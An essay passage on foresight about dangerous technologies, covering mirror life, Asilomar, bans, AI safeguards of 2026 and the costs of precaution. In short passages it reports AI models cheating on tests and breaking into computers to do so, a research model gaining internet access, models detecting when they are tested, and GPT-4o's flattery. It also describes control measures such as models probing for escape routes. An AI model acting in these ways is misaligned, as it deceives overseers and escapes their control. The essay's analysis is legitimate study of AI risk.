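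MacAskill and Ord promoted an earlier version of the idea, the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity, once safe, would debate what a good future is. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a set of excerpts, Hanson objects that irreversible change is normal, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He argues that preventing this for centuries would take global coordination far "stronger and more intrusive" than preventing a few disasters such as nuclear war would. A world government set up to keep the future open might therefore become a permanent regime itself.

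The proposal for a viatopia has a similar tension. MacAskill's provisional list of conditions includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. This would partly lock in those arrangements, along with any mistakes in how they let people debate and decide. Because a viatopia keeps options open, a later generation could also choose a dystopia. And during the wait, people would go on dying of diseases that faster progress might have cured.

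Smaller measures avoid some of these problems. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that treaties on digital minds or space should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. Such rules would leave most social change alone and delay only a few decisions that are especially hard to reverse. *How to Make the Future Better*, the last essay in the *Better Futures* series, presents its own suggestions as only potential actions. Countries would give up very little by accepting a temporary ban on claiming other star systems now, when nobody can reach them. Once a country could reach them, it would have a strong reason to break the ban before anyone else did, because it might be able to keep whatever it took.

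## Where foresight has worked, and what it needs

People find it easiest to give up something before anyone has it. Since late 2024, biologists have been trying to give up mirror life, which some of them once hoped to create.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Natural enzymes can't easily break down mirror molecules, so drugs made from them could last longer in the body. Mirror bacteria might be a way to manufacture these drugs.

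In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting, high-risk projects to the US National Science Foundation. One of their leading ideas was to make mirror bacteria (Stephen Ornes, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year the foundation gave $3 million to a project to build mirror cells (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Chinese and European funders also supported work toward mirror cells (Zadeh, *The Doomsday Organism*).

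Some early enthusiasts expected mirror life to be safe because it would hardly interact with ordinary life. But a group of scientists pointed out in 1992 that this would also protect it from attack, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Few people followed this up until 2019, when the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Ornes reports that someone there had suggested looking into mirror life.

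In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of 299 pages. The lead author, Katarzyna Adamala, had herself worked towards mirror cells. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, say that most of them had doubted at first that the risk was serious. Their argument has several steps:

1. A mirror bacterium could find food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness.
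2. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might leave it alone.
3. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably lead animals to produce antibodies.
4. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small wounds and the lining of the gut. Mirror bacteria might then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.

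Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Designers could make the bacterium depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, and another laboratory could deliberately remove the safeguard. Medicines could protect some patients but not a whole ecosystem.

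They therefore recommended that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which chemists can make without bacteria. According to Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, all known research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

Scientists have since met in Manchester, at the US National Academies and, in September 2026, in Singapore. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by two of the Singapore hosts for The Straits Times, describes the situation that autumn. A scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, but no binding global ban exists. In July the United States stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms,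 in a footnote to its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

Scientists still disagree about how early to stop work towards mirror life. Some want to forbid mirror ribosomes, according to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, so a mirror one could help to make drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Others doubt that the alarm is justified, including the biochemist Andrew Ellington, quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Nobody can settle by experiment how dangerous a mirror organism would be without making one.

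Mirror life is the clearest case so far of people foreseeing a disaster on the way to something they wanted. The technical report warned that well-intentioned research would probably have led to mirror life by default. But the hardest part may be still to come, because the restraint has not yet had to hold against someone who wants to build a mirror microbe and is able to. Nobody could have made one by now anyway. Researchers estimate that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

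### The Asilomar conference

Biologists had restrained themselves once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into bacteria that live in the human gut, but put the experiment off when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that spliced in DNA from animal viruses.

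About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules, ending a pause of about seven months. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside. A few, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous microbes, remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

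Critics have complained more about what the meeting left out than about its rules. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Yet in the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly began using the new methods to develop weapons, and in 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Nearly all the participants were scientists, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected that they were making public policy in private. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the pause had been unnecessary. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but that could be because the rules worked or because the danger was never great.

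After Asilomar, researchers could start with weakened bacteria, see what happened and adjust the rules. Adamala and colleagues reject this approach for mirror life because the first mistake might be irreversible.

### What helped, and whether AI has it

The philosopher Anders Sandberg compared many successful and failed attempts to ban technologies. He explains in *Differential Technology Development* that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can impose and enforce the ban. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and most countries banned human cloning, which hardly anyone wanted. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. Sandberg adds that no ban has been completely effective.

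AI has few leading developers. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates cited by a UN panel (UN News, 2026). Companies in these two countries make almost all leading general-purpose models. This concentration is about as favourable as in the case of CFCs. But only training needs such large facilities. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with modest equipment can copy and run it, so a published model is more like encryption.

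Stopping work on AI would mean giving up far more than stopping work on mirror life. Biologists could separate mirror bacteria, which had few benefits, from mirror molecules, which had many. With AI, the same model that helps a chemist find a drug may also be able to help a terrorist. Developers can still give up some things without losing much, such as letting a model use the live internet while it trains.

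The path to disaster is also less clear for AI than for mirror bacteria. Other scientists can check each step of the argument about mirror bacteria against known biology. Evidence already supports parts of the argument about AI. Some models, for example, cheat on tests and break into other computers to do it. But experts disagree about whether these faults will grow into something nobody can stop.

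Some AI insiders have resigned in protest, and more than a thousand employees have asked for tools to slow development. But the biologists who warned about mirror life were a large part of the small group able to make it, and they gave up their own projects. AI employees who resign are easier to replace, and many others keep building AI while warning about it.

### The safeguards of late 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look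 for ways out so that staff can close them. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI also now requires safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside both leading companies. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently on an agreed range of subjects, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

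Governments have moved more slowly. The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to seek agreement on the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact could include the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because both are G20 members.

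| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A pause by one company | A fault that staff have noticed but not yet fixed | A fault nobody has noticed, and whatever rivals do meanwhile |
| A safety case | A missing test or a weak argument, if reviewers are willing to refuse | A danger that nobody thought to include |
| Outside evaluators | A risk that the company plays down | Problems outside the agreed subjects, or that current tests can't reveal |
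| The EU's high-risk duties | Careless automation of decisions about people, as in Robodebt | Anything before late 2027, and accidents during a developer's own research |
| The Manchester Compact | Incidents that a country or company would otherwise keep quiet | Secret projects, and everything until countries agree and comply |

OpenAI might well have made a successful safety case for the flattering version of GPT-4o, since it had no test for flattery. The UN panel warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. A safety case must therefore rely on tests, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

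The first three safeguards are designed to find faults in a model, so they would not detect a country gradually coming to rely on AI that works as intended. Human oversight under the Manchester Compact might slow this, depending on whether the people in charge could bear the consequences of overruling the AI.

### When precaution does harm

Precaution can itself be a well-meant mistake. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations sooner than it had planned. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that fossil fuels had replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

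The remedy can also give someone too much power. A response to a risk may do more harm than good, a danger known as "response risk". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think this danger is high for anyone who studies human extinction. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments claim emergency powers in response to a threat and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and based much of its later surveillance on that law. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run states may both claim more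 powers and handle disasters worse.

Cremer and Kemp are especially critical of Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance, because a threat of extinction could justify almost anything. They would rather ban the dangerous technology and let ordinary citizens decide which risks to take. Mirror life supports their preference for bans, because forbidding one well-defined organism takes far less policing than watching everyone. But citizens can also be too cautious, as with Germany's popular decision to close its nuclear reactors.

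Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, applies a similar worry to AI. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies would make them harder to misuse but would also concentrate power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) describes how this might go wrong. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only AI laboratories and the security services have them. China responds with its own secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

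Barak finds a pause most convincing as a way to let safety research catch up, and he wants research on how countries could verify one. But he warns that a pause on new models might entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. Developers might also disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and inspections strict enough to catch them could become another source of power. He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, wide access otherwise, and capable AI for the courts, legislators and journalists who watch the government.

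Barak's employer profits from wide access, but part of his case has independent support. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, whereas a fault in a secret military model might stay hidden for years. The argument is weaker for abilities that a few people could use to kill millions, because public scrutiny helps only if enough people survive the first mistake. In response, Barak proposes watching for misuse closely enough that criminals would fear detection.

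Delay can also do harm. Suppose advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year. Delaying it by one year would then lose five million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 1,600. People who think that AI is very dangerous will consider this a small reduction, and they would accept an even smaller one if they counted future generations. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all if companies spent the year racing to sell their existing models, or moved research into secret laboratories.

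The new American policy on biology has already drawn this objection. It stops federal funding for work on mirror organisms, where little is lost by stopping. It also stops funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes microbes more harmful or more contagious. Some specialists fear that this second restriction will leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The policy exempts work on essential medical products, so any loss of preparedness will depend partly on which research reviewers decide to exempt.

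### Thinking ahead without fixing on the worst case

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks people can prepare for AI without predicting how everything will turn out. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), he recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures we can reasonably understand from present AI and institutions. Within that range, we can look for particular hazards and opportunities. For example, AI agents will enter an economy that a few large technology companies dominate, so they are likely to concentrate power further. This may be avoidable, and it is a specific problem that designers and regulators can work on.

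Lazar cites work on biased software as an example of successful foresight. Researchers showed early on that programs trained on past decisions about people could discriminate against minorities, and they proposed ways to measure and reduce the bias. Lazar thinks the harm has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear, partly because they warned about it. That is plausible but hard to prove, for the same reason that nobody can tell how much the Asilomar rules achieved.

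He objects to thinking only about the worst case because it offers no guidance for the more likely futures in which AI kills nobody but changes society irreversibly. For mirror life, the worst case was reason enough to act, because people lost almost nothing by giving it up. Most precautions with AI require larger sacrifices, so people need to know which hazard each one reduces and what it might make worse.

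The method becomes less reliable as AI moves further from anything we know. Lazar suspects that even transformative AI is close enough to what we know for the method to work, because today's companies will probably build it with similar techniques. If that is right, we should ask some questions before it arrives. Lazar would ask any company that aims to build superintelligence, however safe, how voters are supposed to keep control of it.
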